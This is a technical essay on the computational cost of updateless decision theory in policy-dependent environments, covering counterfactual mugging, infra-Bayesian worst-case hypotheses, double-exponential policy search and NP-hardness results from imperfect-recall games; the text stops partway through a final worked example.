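# The computational cost of updateless policy optimization in policy-dependent environments

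## Environments that respond to a whole policy

Updateless decision theory is a proposal for how an agent should act when something in its surroundings can predict it. Wei Dai proposed it on the forum LessWrong in 2009. In the form that most later work uses, the agent looks for the best complete plan before observing anything, then follows that plan even in situations where the prescribed action loses. The plan must cover situations that never arise, because a predictor may react to what the agent would have done in them.

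If nothing in the environment predicts an agent's policy, the agent can find its best plan one situation at a time, as standard planning methods do. With predictors, an action that looks best in its own situation can make the whole plan worse. The agent can instead compare complete plans, but their number grows doubly exponentially with the length of the interaction. Researchers have therefore looked for kinds of predictors, and ways of representing them, that allow planning with less computation. One line of this work, infra-Bayesianism, starts from sets of possible environments instead of a single one.

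### Histories, policies and expected utility

An agent interacts with an environment for *n* steps, where *n* is called the horizon. At each step it takes an action from a finite set *A* and then receives an observation from a finite set *O*. A history is the string of observations received so far; before the first step it is the empty string. A policy, written π, assigns an action to every history of fewer than *n* observations, including histories that will never occur. Policies here are deterministic, but an agent can randomize by taking an action that consults a random number generator and receiving the result as an observation.

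A utility function *U* gives a number to each complete history of *n* observations. Payments count as observations, so whatever an action costs shows up in the history. Together, a policy and an environment determine a probability P(*h* | π) for every complete history *h*. The expected utility of the policy is the average of the utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

EU(π) = Σ P(*h* | π) · *U*(*h*), summed over all complete histories *h*.

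How hard it is to find the best policy depends on what the environment takes as input. An ordinary environment takes the observations so far and the agent's actions so far, including the current one, and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. A policy-dependent environment takes the agent's entire policy instead of its actions. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, a post in Brittany Gelb's introductory series on infra-Bayesianism, writes the first kind as a function (*A* × *O*)\* × *A* → Δ*O*, where the star stands for strings of any length and Δ*O* is the set of probability distributions over *O*. It writes the second kind as Π × *O*^(<*n*) → Δ*O*, where Π is the set of all policies and *O*^(<*n*) is the set of histories at which the agent must act.

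If two policies prescribe the same actions at some history *h* and at every history leading to it, an ordinary environment must give both the same probabilities for the next observation. A policy-dependent environment may give them different probabilities because the policies differ somewhere else, perhaps at a history that can no longer occur.

Most research on artificial agents assumes an ordinary environment, one that is separate from the agent and that the agent affects only through its actions. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls this assumption dualism. It is accurate for a program that plays chess, but it fails when other agents run the same source code or when a predictor can read that code.

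### Solving an ordinary environment backwards

Suppose an agent draws a token from one of two urns. The left urn yields a green or red token with equal probability, and the right urn always yields a blue one. The agent then either sells the token at a fixed price or opens it and keeps what is inside. A green token sells for 30 and contains 60, a red one sells for 20 and contains nothing, and a blue one sells for 35 and contains 25.

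Backward induction starts from the last decision. The agent should open a green token, for 60, and sell a red or blue one, for 20 or 35 respectively. It then uses these values as the prizes for drawing each colour and moves back to the choice of urn. The left urn is worth ½ · 60 + ½ · 20 = 40 and the right urn is worth 35, so the agent draws from the left. It has found the best of 2⁴ = 16 policies with four comparisons of two actions each.

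The general rule has the same shape. Let *V*(*h*) be the value of standing at history *h*, with the actions taken so far recorded alongside the observations. At the end of the interaction *V* equals the utility. Before the end,

*V*(*h*) = the maximum over actions *a* of Σ P(*o* | *h*, *a*) · *V*(*ho*), summed over next observations *o*,

where *ho* is the history *h* extended by *o*. Everitt and colleagues compute decisions from recursive value functions of this kind, over a lifetime of fixed length. They do so to secure time consistency, meaning that the agent later carries out the actions it planned. An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead, so that its horizon moves along with it, can lack this property.

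Backward induction works because the value of each prize doesn't depend on what the agent would do with the others. A green token is worth 60 whatever the agent would do with a red one. A predictor can remove this independence. Suppose the owner of the left urn adds 50 to the contents of every green token if he foresees that the agent would open a red one. At the red token, selling still brings 20 and opening still brings nothing, so the agent sells under backward induction, for an expected value of ½ · 60 + ½ · 20 = 40. The policy of opening both colours is worth ½ · 110 + ½ · 0 = 55. Comparing the options at the red token alone misses this difference of 15, because the agent receives the extra 50 only when it holds a green token.

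### Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the best-known decision problem involving a predictor. A transparent box holds 1,000 dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Beforehand, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take that box alone, and otherwise left it empty. In MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Newcomb's Problem* (2019), the predictor is 99 percent accurate. The policy of taking only the opaque box is then worth 0.99 · 1,000,000 = 990,000 dollars on average, while taking both is worth 0.01 · 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 dollars.

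Yet taking both boxes brings 1,000 dollars more whatever the opaque box contains. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, therefore recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the contents and recommends taking only the opaque box. Philosophers have not settled the matter. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, cited by Everitt and colleagues, 31.4 percent favoured two boxes and 21.3 percent favoured one. The predictor doesn't have to be nearly perfect for the problem to arise. At these stakes, the policy of taking one box earns more on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

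Newcomb's problem is a relatively easy case for planning because the agent acts only once, so its whole policy is a single action that it actually takes. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* observes that, with a perfect predictor, the problem is equivalent to an ordinary environment in which taking only the opaque box makes it full and taking both boxes makes it empty. An agent that plans action by action in this environment gets the million. This approach can fail when the prediction concerns a history that may not occur, as in versions where the agent sees the contents of both boxes before choosing.

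Counterfactual mugging is a simple problem in which the environment responds to the agent's whole policy. Omega, the usual name for a perfect and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for 10 dollars. On heads, Omega gives the agent 100 dollars if and only if the agent would have paid on tails. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) used stakes of 100 and 10,000 dollars, which are reduced here to keep the arithmetic simple.

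| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails | Expected utility before the toss | Utility once the agent has seen tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | +100 | −10 | 45 | −10 |
| Refuse on tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the coin is flipped, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ · 100 − ½ · 10 = 45. Once the coin has come up tails, paying loses 10. No ordinary environment could produce the payoff on heads, because the agent makes no decision there, yet the sum it receives depends on the action its policy specifies for tails. Backward induction compares −10 with 0 at the tails history and selects refusal, which gives a policy with an expected value of 0.

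The same calculation works for a fallible predictor. If Omega predicts correctly with probability *p*, whichever policy the agent has, the expected value of paying, calculated in advance, exceeds that of refusing by 100*p* − 55, so paying is better whenever *p* exceeds 0.55. Versions of the problem differ. Omega asks for money on heads in Gelb's post and in the account that Vanessa Kosoy, one of the founders of infra-Bayesianism, gave on the podcast AXRP. Kosoy also raises the prize to a million dollars.

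### Updateless choice

An agent chooses updatelessly if it finds the policy π\* with the highest expected utility before any observation,

π\* = argmax EU(π) over all policies π,

and then takes the action π\*(*h*) at whatever history *h* it meets. An observation tells the agent which entry of the plan to look up, while the branches that the observation has ruled out keep their full weight in the calculation. In counterfactual mugging the updateless agent therefore pays. An agent that updates first gives heads a probability of zero once it sees tails, and it keeps its 10.

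Nesov left open whether paying is rational. The coin has already landed, the agent will never meet Omega again, and it gains nothing by handing over the money. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, to block the reply that a copy of the agent in some parallel world collects the prize. The argument for paying is that if the agent had known of the game before the toss, it would have bound itself to pay, for instance by signing a contract with a penalty for refusing. Kosoy made the same point on AXRP, saying that agents using classical decision theories would commit to paying if they could, but need an external mechanism to do so. An updateless agent pays without a contract because it follows the policy it would have chosen before the toss.

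The word "before" in the definition refers to a prior, the probabilities with which the agent starts, and the best policy can change with that prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, who rewards people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent meets No-mega with probability *q*, and No-mega's reward is also 100. Paying Omega is then worth 45(1 − *q*) as a policy, and refusing is worth 100*q*. The updateless agent pays only if *q* is below 9/29, or about 0.31, a threshold that another commenter derived for the same ratio of stakes. The best policy therefore depends on the odds of meetings that may never take place, and the formula for π\* requires all such odds as inputs.

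All calculations below maximize utility. Some papers, such as *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*, instead minimize loss, usually on a scale from 0 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst. In counterfactual mugging with stakes of 10 and 100, an outcome with utility *u* has loss (100 − *u*)/110, so paying has an expected loss of 0.5 and refusing has an expected loss of 10/11, about 0.91. Converting the loss from paying back to utility gives 100 − 110 · 0.5 = 45, the value in the table.

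### Hypotheses with a worst member

A realistic agent cannot write down a complete description of its environment, since the world is more complicated than any model that fits inside the agent. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning and decision for such agents, developed since 2020 by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel with writing the text and filling in the proofs. The theory builds on imprecise probability, an older field that uses sets of probability distributions instead of a single one. In its simplest form, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of environments. Such a set can fix one feature of the world, for example that every second bit in a stream is 0, without assigning any probabilities to the other bits.

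The agent scores a policy by its expected utility in the worst member of the set, and chooses the policy with the highest score. For a hypothesis *H* it solves

max over π of min over *e* in *H* of EU(π, *e*),

where EU(π, *e*) is the expected utility of policy π in environment *e*. The score is a guarantee: if the true environment belongs to *H*, the agent can expect at least that much. The opening post of Gelb's series, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, illustrates the rule with a betting game. Omega asks one of two unrelated yes-or-no questions, and for each question "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be true. A correct bet wins 1.10 dollars, a wrong bet loses 1 dollar, and the agent may decline. An agent that assumes Omega's choice of question has nothing to do with its own answers expects to gain 5 cents a round. But it is right about both questions only a quarter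 of the time, and in all other cases Omega can pick one that it gets wrong, so it actually loses 47.5 cents a round on average. An infra-Bayesian agent admits every way in which Omega might select the question. Whatever bets it considers, some member of the set makes them lose on average, so it declines and keeps its money.

Which environment in the set makes the agent's bets lose depends on the bets. If the agent always answers yes, the worst rule for Omega is to look for a question whose true answer is no. If the agent always answers no, the worst rule is the opposite. Each rule is a fixed way of selecting questions and doesn't refer to the agent's policy. The policy matters because the agent takes the minimum separately for each policy it considers, so different policies can have different worst environments. Diffractor and Vanessa call whatever picks the worst case Murphy. In their view,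 because Murphy picks after the policy is settled, the policy can influence which environment the agent faces, even though every environment in the set responds only to actions actually taken. *Belief functions and decision theory* uses this influence to represent predictors, together with the Nirvana trick, which makes a wrong prediction so good for the agent that the worst case never contains one.

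The same minimum can also prevent the agent from using backward induction. If the agent changes its action at one history, a different member of the set may become the worst, which may change the values of its actions at every other history. Unless the set has special structure that prevents this, the agent must still compare whole policies.

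## Exhaustive search over policies

The most direct way to make an updateless choice is to list every policy, compute the expected utility of each, and choose the best. Dai's original proposal, now called UDT1.0, needed less computation because it chose only the action for the situation at hand. In 2010 he found a problem that this rule can get wrong and replaced the rule with a search over whole policies, now called UDT1.1.

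### Choosing one action at a time

Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) treats the agent as an algorithm *S*. It receives an input *X*, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output *Y*. The world is a program, or several, that calls *S* at some points as it runs. A predictor is a part of the world program that also calls *S*, or that calls something logically equivalent to it. For each possible output, the agent works out how the world would run if *S* answered *X* with *Y*, and it returns the output with the highest expected utility. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally. In the notation used here, the agent maximizes

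EU(*X*, *Y*) = Σ M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) · *U*(*E*), summed over all possible runs *E* of the world programs,

where M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability of run *E* if the algorithm answers *X* with *Y*. Dai calls the source of these probabilities a "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it works.

Counterfactual mugging is one of Dai's examples. On tails, the world program calls *S* with the input "tails", and on heads it runs Omega's prediction of that same answer. An agent that receives the input "tails" still counts both branches, because the rule does not set the probability of heads to zero. If the payment is 10 and the reward is 100, paying has an expected value of 45 and refusing has an expected value of 0, so the agent pays.

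That took two evaluations. In general, UDT1.0 makes |*A*| evaluations at each step, or *n* · |*A*| over a whole interaction, which is 20 for two actions and ten steps. If the rule always found the best policy, updateless choice would need very few evaluations. But this count excludes the computation inside M. To know what follows from an action at one history, the agent may need to know what it would do at the others, which it is still working out.

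### Two copies that must choose differently

Dai's counterexample turns on this gap. Omega copies the agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses option A or option B, without communicating. If they choose differently, each receives 10 dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. There are four ways to map the two inputs to outputs:

| Answer to "1" | Answer to "2" | Dollars for each copy |
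|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| B | B | 0 |
| A | B | 10 |
| B | A | 10 |

Under UDT1.0, copy 1 considers what its choice implies about the other copy's choice. If choosing A implies that the other copy also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that the other copy chooses B, and both options look worthless. If choosing A instead implies that the other copy chooses B, and choosing B implies that it chooses A, then both options look worth $10, and copy 1 may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

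UDT1.1 evaluates all four maps. In McAllister's version, M takes a map *f* instead of an input and an output, and the agent finds the best *f* without using any input, then looks up *f*(*X*). Two maps tie at 10 dollars, so the agent still needs a tie-breaking rule. Both copies use the same rule and therefore choose the same map, which assigns them different options. Under UDT1.0, the tie is between outputs, so using the same rule leads both copies to the same option.

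Dai (2002) encountered a related difficulty in an email about two copies of one person whose choices interact. He concluded that the case calls for game theory, even though the copies have the same preferences.

With a suitable M, the two copies can coordinate under UDT1.0. If copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B, it chooses A, and if copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A, it chooses B. Both beliefs are then true, but the opposite pair would also be true if the copies held it, and UDT1.0 doesn't specify how they settle on the same pair. Accurate beliefs can also support a bad outcome. In an example from LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between 10 and 20 dollars. Someone simulates what it would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. If the agent is confident that its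 counterpart takes 10, it also takes 10, since asking for 20 would bring nothing. UDT1.1 compares the maps and always takes 20.

Appel describes such cases as a game between versions of the agent at different histories, all with the same utility function. In a Nash equilibrium of such a game, no single player gains by switching, but some other combination of choices may be better for everyone. Taking 10 dollars after both results of the coin toss is an equilibrium of this kind.

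This also limits a search that takes less computation, which starts from a complete policy and changes one entry at a time as long as expected utility rises. It solves the problem of the two copies, because when it starts from A and A, changing either answer raises the payoff from 0 to 10. In the coin example, it can start at 10 and 10 and stay there, because each single change lowers the payoff to 0. To reach 20 and 20, it must change both entries together. If Omega can make payoffs depend on any combination of the agent's actions, a search may have to change any number of entries together, and in the worst case it must consider every policy.

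### Counting the policies

At horizon *n*, the agent must act at 1 + |*O*| + |*O*|² + … + |*O*|^(*n*−1) histories, or 2^*n* − 1 if there are two possible observations. Choosing among |*A*| actions at each history gives roughly |*A*|^(|*O*|^*n*) policies. The table gives the exact numbers for two actions and two observations, and the time a computer would need to evaluate all the policies at a billion per second.

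| Horizon | Histories | Policies | Time for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 2^31, about 2.1 × 10^9 | 2 seconds |
| 6 | 63 | 2^63, about 9.2 × 10^18 | 292 years |
| 7 | 127 | 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38 | 5.4 × 10^21 years |
| 10 | 1,023 | 2^1023, about 9.0 × 10^307 | 2.8 × 10^291 years |

The running time of exhaustive search is exponential in the number of histories, which is itself exponential in the horizon, so the running time is double-exponential in the horizon. Each additional step squares the number of policies and then doubles it, so a faster computer hardly helps. A computer a billion times faster would finish horizon 6 in about 9 seconds but would still take trillions of years for horizon 7.

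The time needed to evaluate a single policy matters little by comparison. At horizon 10, a policy's expected utility is a sum of 1,024 terms, one for each complete history. Backward induction in an ordinary environment of the same size also takes far less computation than exhaustive search. It makes one comparison for each sequence of past actions and observations, or 349,525 at horizon 10.

Work on decision theory often sets aside the computation this search requires. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* develops a policy-based form of causal decision theory for an agent with unlimited computational resources. Dai says that he describes UDT1.0 as a brute force search only for simplicity, and that a real agent would want something cleverer.

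Dai also suggests a shortcut, for an example with no predictor. Ten balls, five red and five white, are drawn from an urn one by one, and before each draw the agent states a probability that the ball will be red. Its score rewards accurate probabilities. He proposes generating a random function from histories to predictions, computing its average score, and repeating this many times to find a function close to the best one. This would take an enormous number of repetitions. The agent must predict at 671 histories, and if it draws each prediction uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that all of them fall within 0.1 of the correct value is below 1 in 10^468. A good average score doesn't require accuracy at every rare history, but a random function would still have to get hundreds of predictions roughly right at the same time.

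### An environment that rewards a single policy

Better algorithms can't always avoid exhaustive search. Appel points out that for any policy π, there is an environment that gives the agent a good outcome if its policy is exactly π and a terrible one otherwise. If the good outcome scores 1 and the terrible one 0, a policy that agrees with π at 1,022 of 1,023 histories scores 0, the same as a policy that agrees with π at none of them.

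A search that can only test policies submits one, receives its expected utility and then decides which to submit next. If only one policy is rewarded, each failed test rules out only the policy tested. If that rewarded policy is chosen uniformly at random from *N* policies, the search has found it after *k* tests with probability at most *k*/*N*, whatever the order of the tests. At horizon 10, a billion tests per second for 32 years would give a chance of about 1 in 10^290. In the worst case, the search must test all but one of the policies before it can identify the rewarded one. Enumeration is therefore about as good as any other method of this kind.

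This argument doesn't cover a search that can read the environment's program. At horizon 10, a program could store the rewarded policy as a list of 1,023 bits and compare the agent's policy with it. A planner that reads the program can copy the list. The search was hard because the planner could only test policies, so showing that planning is hard for an agent that knows its environment completely requires a different argument, such as the NP-hardness proofs for games with imperfect recall.

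### The size of the description

How demanding enumeration looks also depends on how the agent receives its environment. A table describing a general policy-dependent environment has a separate row for each policy. With two actions and two observations, each row needs only one probability per history, so the table holds 31 · 2^31, or about 67 billion, numbers at horizon 5 and about 9 × 10^310 at horizon 10. The table's size, like the number of policies, grows double-exponentially with the horizon.

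Given such a table, exhaustive search takes time roughly proportional to the table's length, since the agent evaluates each policy by reading the numbers in that policy's row once. Any method that is sure to find the best policy must look at nearly every row, because the only good policy could be in a row it skipped.

An agent could not store the table, nor could it learn the table from experience, because a single interaction shows the results of only one policy. Appel argues that UDT1.1 hides this problem by placing all the information in the prior. The agent never updates, but its calculation uses a double-exponential amount of data about how the environment responds to policies, and the theory does not explain where the data came from. He concludes that further progress requires restricting the class of environments.

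The amount of computation planning requires is therefore a serious question only for environments with short descriptions, which an agent could possess. The usual examples have short descriptions. *Understanding Functional Decision Theory as Program Search* (2026) treats the environment as a program that takes a policy as input and returns a utility, and the decision rule as a search for the policy with the highest utility. Its program for Newcomb's problem is a few lines long and calls the policy twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. Its program for a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins calls the policy once for each twin, and returns 10 if both cooperate and −5 if both defect. Each example allows only two policies, so the search needs two evaluations. In longer interactions, the number of policies grows as in the table above, even though the program may grow very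 little.

### Searching only short programs

An agent could instead search only the policies that short programs compute. There are 2^(*L*+1) − 1 strings of at most *L* bits, and this number does not depend on the horizon. For *L* = 30 it is roughly 2.1 billion, about the number of policies at horizon 5. Some of these programs never halt, and no general method can identify all of them, so the search needs a time limit for each program.

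The search then misses almost all policies. At horizon 10, programs of at most 30 bits compute at most one policy in 2^992. If an environment rewards a single policy chosen at random, every policy the search tries will almost certainly earn zero. The agent could raise *L* until the search covers every policy, but most policies have no description much shorter than a list of their actions. That list takes 1,023 bits, so the search would again have at least 2^1023 candidates. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* uses the same fact to conclude that a program too short to store all the input-output pairs it reproduces must be doing something other than looking them up.

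Where good behaviour follows a simple rule, the restriction is much less of a drawback. In Dai's urn, the best prediction is always the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left. A program can compute this in one line, while a table of predictions would need 671 entries. But even one line is long for a blind search, because 20 characters of eight bits each allow 2^160, or about 1.5 × 10^48, possible lines. Practical methods therefore try to search in a better order. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2002) reused solutions to earlier tasks to guide a search over programs, which made the search 1,000 times faster in its experiments. If each additional bit doubles the number of candidates, a search that is 1,000 times faster can cover programs about ten bits longer in the same time.

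If an environment has a short description, a limit on program length alone need not exclude the best policy. Suppose a program of *K* bits specifies the environment, the horizon and the utility function, and always halts. A second program can combine this one with fixed code that enumerates all policies, evaluates each in that environment and returns the best policy's action for the current history. This second program is only slightly longer than *K* bits and computes the updateless policy exactly, but it takes double-exponential time to run. A search over short programs would include it, but any realistic time limit would stop it long before it returned an action. The agent would then find the updateless policy only if a faster program of permitted length computes the same actions, and whether one exists depends on the environment.

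## Hardness results from games with imperfect recall

Game theorists have studied how much computation it takes to plan for players who forget what they knew or did earlier. Their theorems also cover agents that a predictor simulates. Finding the best policy in advance is NP-hard, even for a planner that knows its environment completely, and even if each payoff depends on only two of the agent's choices. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem's description. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems.

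### Simulation as forgetting

Game theory represents a decision problem as a tree. At each point where the tree branches, either chance or the player selects the branch, and every path ends in a payoff. Points that the player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must follow the same rule at all of them. Information sets correspond to the histories of an updateless policy, since each represents all the information the agent has when it acts. A player has perfect recall if it always remembers which information sets it has passed through and what it did there, and imperfect recall otherwise.

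If a predictor runs a copy of the agent that sees exactly what the real agent would see, the copy's choice and the real choice belong to the same information set. The real agent generally lacks the information its simulated copy had earlier, so the two together behave like one player with imperfect recall. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) give this as one reason to study such players in AI in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*.

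In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, every path passes through the same information set twice, first in the simulation and then for real. If the agent takes only the opaque box with probability *x*, independently each time, its expected utility is

1,000,000*x*² + 1,001,000*x*(1 − *x*) + 1,000(1 − *x*)² = 1,000 + 999,000*x*.

The best choice is *x* = 1, which earns the million. For a deterministic agent, the result is the same if the predictor studies the agent's program without running it, because the payoffs depend on the agent's answer in the same way.

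Counterfactual mugging has a simpler tree. Omega asks the real agent to pay if the coin lands tails, and asks a simulated copy that sees tails if it lands heads. The two requests form one information set, and paying with probability *x* has an expected value of 45*x*. No path contains an earlier choice for the agent to forget, so the game has perfect recall. If an agent sees tails, thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or the copy, and cares about the real agent's money, it expects to gain 45 by paying. It can work this out without searching over policies. Imperfect recall arises when a predictor consults several of the agent's answers on the same path, or the same answer more than once.

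### The absent-minded driver

The standard example of a forgetful player comes from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver must leave the highway at the second exit to get home. He cannot tell the exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and driving past both pays 1. Always leaving therefore earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. If he continues with probability *p*, deciding afresh at each exit, his expected payoff is

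4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The example has no predictor, but Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* treats it as a Newcomb-like problem in which the two decisions are correlated only because of the agent's poor memory.

When the driver reaches an exit, he may want to change his plan even though he has learned nothing unexpected. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so he believes with probability 3/5 that he is at the first. If he now chooses a new *p* for this exit and any later one, 1/3 looks best instead of 2/3. The only plan he would not want to change at an exit is to continue with probability 4/9. When he sets out, that plan is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, while the best plan is worth about 1.33.

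The conflict disappears if the driver treats his choice at the other exit as fixed by the original plan. Leaving then has an expected payoff of 2/5 · 4 = 1.6, and continuing has the same expected payoff, 3/5 · 2 + 2/5 · 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply to Piccione and Rubinstein that planning and acting involve different considerations but that no paradox follows. Piccione and Rubinstein find both ways of reasoning at the exit plausible, but regard committing to the best advance plan as the right rule of behaviour.

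With imperfect recall, a policy can be suboptimal even if no change at a single information set improves it. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a player moves twice and forgets the first move. Choosing right both times is best, but a player who plans to choose left both times also gains nothing by changing either move alone. With perfect recall, a policy that no such change improves is optimal, given suitable beliefs at the information sets it never reaches. Backward induction relies on this property.

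### A predictor that checks a formula

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "*x*₁ is true, or *x*₂ is false, or *x*₅ is true". Each clause gives required values for three variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has its required value. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause, and MAX-3SAT is to find an assignment that satisfies as many as possible. Both are NP-hard.

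Tewolde and colleagues use a game built from such a formula in one of their proofs. Their game has no predictor, and the version here adds one as an illustration. For each variable there is a history at which the agent sees the variable's name and answers "true" or "false". The predictor draws one of *n* clauses at random, predicts the agent's answers to its three variables, and pays 1 if they satisfy the clause. The expected utility of a policy is then

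EU(π) = (number of clauses that π satisfies)/*n*.

The best policy solves MAX-3SAT, and it earns a reward of 1 exactly when the whole formula is satisfiable. The predictor bases the reward only on its predictions and never has to query the agent, so any two answers at a given history have the same direct effects.

The environment's description is short. In the version without a predictor, chance draws a clause and the player then answers three questions, which gives 15 tree nodes per clause. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses therefore produces a tree with 6,001 nodes, while the agent has 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, policies. The horizon is also short, since seven binary observations are enough to identify one of 100 variables.

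The problem is hard because the player forgets the clause. The player sees only one variable's name and must give the same answer for every clause in which that variable appears. A player who remembered the clause could choose answers to fit it and would earn 1 every time.

If each payment depended on one answer only, planning would be easy. Suppose the predictor draws variable *i* with probability *q*ᵢ and pays *f*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ), where *a*ᵢ is the predicted answer. The expected utility is

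EU(π) = Σ *q*ᵢ · *f*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ), summed over all variables.

Each answer affects one term, so the agent can choose the best answer to every question separately. For 100 variables this takes 200 evaluations.

The problem is already hard when payments depend on two answers. Suppose the agent names one of three colours for each point in a network of points joined by lines. The predictor picks a line at random and pays 1 if the agent would give its two ends different colours. A policy is certain to earn 1 exactly when no line joins two points of the same colour. Deciding whether such a colouring exists is a standard NP-complete problem, meaning that it is both in NP and NP-hard. With two colours, this is easy to decide, because the colour of one point determines the colours of its neighbours. Finding the best policy when there is no such colouring is still NP-hard.

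### The exact results

Koller and Megiddo (1992), in *The Complexity of Two-Person Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form*, showed that deciding whether a player with imperfect recall can guarantee a given payoff is NP-hard. For players with perfect recall, they gave an algorithm that finds the best guaranteed payoff in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. Their games have two players, but the algorithm also covers a single player facing only chance.

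Tewolde and colleagues identify how little imperfect recall is enough to make planning hard for a single player. Some of their conditions involve absent-mindedness, where a path can visit the same information set more than once, as in the absent-minded driver problem. The depth of a tree is the largest number of moves on any path, including chance moves.

| Task | Conditions | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
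| Decide whether some policy reaches a target value | Perfect recall | Polynomial time |
| The same | One information set, depth 3 | NP-hard |
| The same | No absent-mindedness, two actions per information set, depth 4 | NP-hard |
| The same | No absent-mindedness, three actions per information set, depth 3 | NP-hard |
| Find a policy that no single decision point wants to change | No absent-mindedness, depth 6 | CLS-hard |

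The clause game has one chance move and three answers, so it proves the result for depth 4. The result for depth 3 needs only two choices on each path. Tewolde and colleagues derive it from earlier work by Chu and Halpern on two players with the same payoffs.

An agent with one information set has only as many deterministic policies as actions, so the hardness in the second row of the table comes from choosing probabilities. Suppose that the agent names a point in a network, and a predictor runs it twice with independent randomness and pays 1 if a line joins the two points the agent names. A deterministic agent names the same point twice and earns nothing. The best randomized policy spreads its choices evenly over the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, and earns 1 − 1/*k* on average, where *k* is the size of the group. Computing the value of the best policy is therefore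 at least as hard as computing *k*, which is NP-hard.

Randomization can help only in games with absent-mindedness. If no path visits an information set twice, the expected utility is linear in the probabilities at each set, so the agent can shift all the probability at one set to a best action without loss, then do the same at the next. With absent-mindedness, products such as *p*² appear, as in the driver's formula. The expected utility is always a polynomial in the action probabilities. Conversely, Tewolde and colleagues show how to build a game for any polynomial. Planning in advance is therefore as hard as maximizing polynomials over sets of probabilities.

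The best probabilities can be irrational, so writing down an exact solution may be difficult. Tewolde and colleagues cite a proof that the exact decision problem is complete for ∃ℝ, a class that contains questions about whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution. This class lies between NP and PSPACE, where PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Allowing a tiny error puts the problem in NP.

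Allowing larger errors doesn't remove the hardness. For games with a single information set, Tewolde and colleagues show that no algorithm can approximate the optimal value to within a fraction ε of the range of possible values in time polynomial in the game's size and 1/ε, unless NP equals ZPP. If the two were equal, randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP without error in polynomial expected time. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also state that for any fixed error ε below 1/8, it is NP-complete to distinguish games in which some policy reaches a value *v* from games in which every policy earns at most *v* − ε.

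The clause game helps explain the 1/8 figure. If each clause contains three different variables, an agent that answers at random satisfies any given clause with probability 7/8, so it earns 0.875 on average with almost no computation. A good but imperfect policy may therefore take little computation to find, while finding the best one is as hard as the full problem.

These bounds measure running time against the size of a tree written out in full. A short program can describe a much larger tree, and planning can then be even harder. In decentralized control, several controllers with separate observations pursue a common reward. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that planning for just two controllers is NEXP-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states in the process. NEXP is the exponential-time version of NP, and its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time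 algorithm. The controllers resemble one agent split into selves that must each act without knowing what the others have seen. Piccione and Rubinstein attribute a similar reading of imperfect recall to Isbell, who in 1957 described the forgetful player as an organization of many agents with the same interests.

### Policies that no single decision would change

Since the best policy is hard to find, an agent might settle for one that looks good from each decision point. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues study two tests for such policies. The first lets the agent change its rule at one information set while the others stay fixed. It is derived from evidential decision theory, in which deviating now is evidence of deviating whenever the same situation recurs. The second is derived from causal decision theory and lets the agent change its action only once, even if the same information set comes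 up again. The best advance policy passes both tests, and any policy that passes the first also passes the second. The tests are equivalent when there is no absent-mindedness.

One of their examples has three different answers. The agent chooses among L, C and R at the first information set, which some paths visit twice, and between X and Y at the second. If *l*, *r* and *x* are the probabilities of L, R and X, its expected utility is

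EU = 5*l* · *r* · *x* + *r*(1 − *x*).

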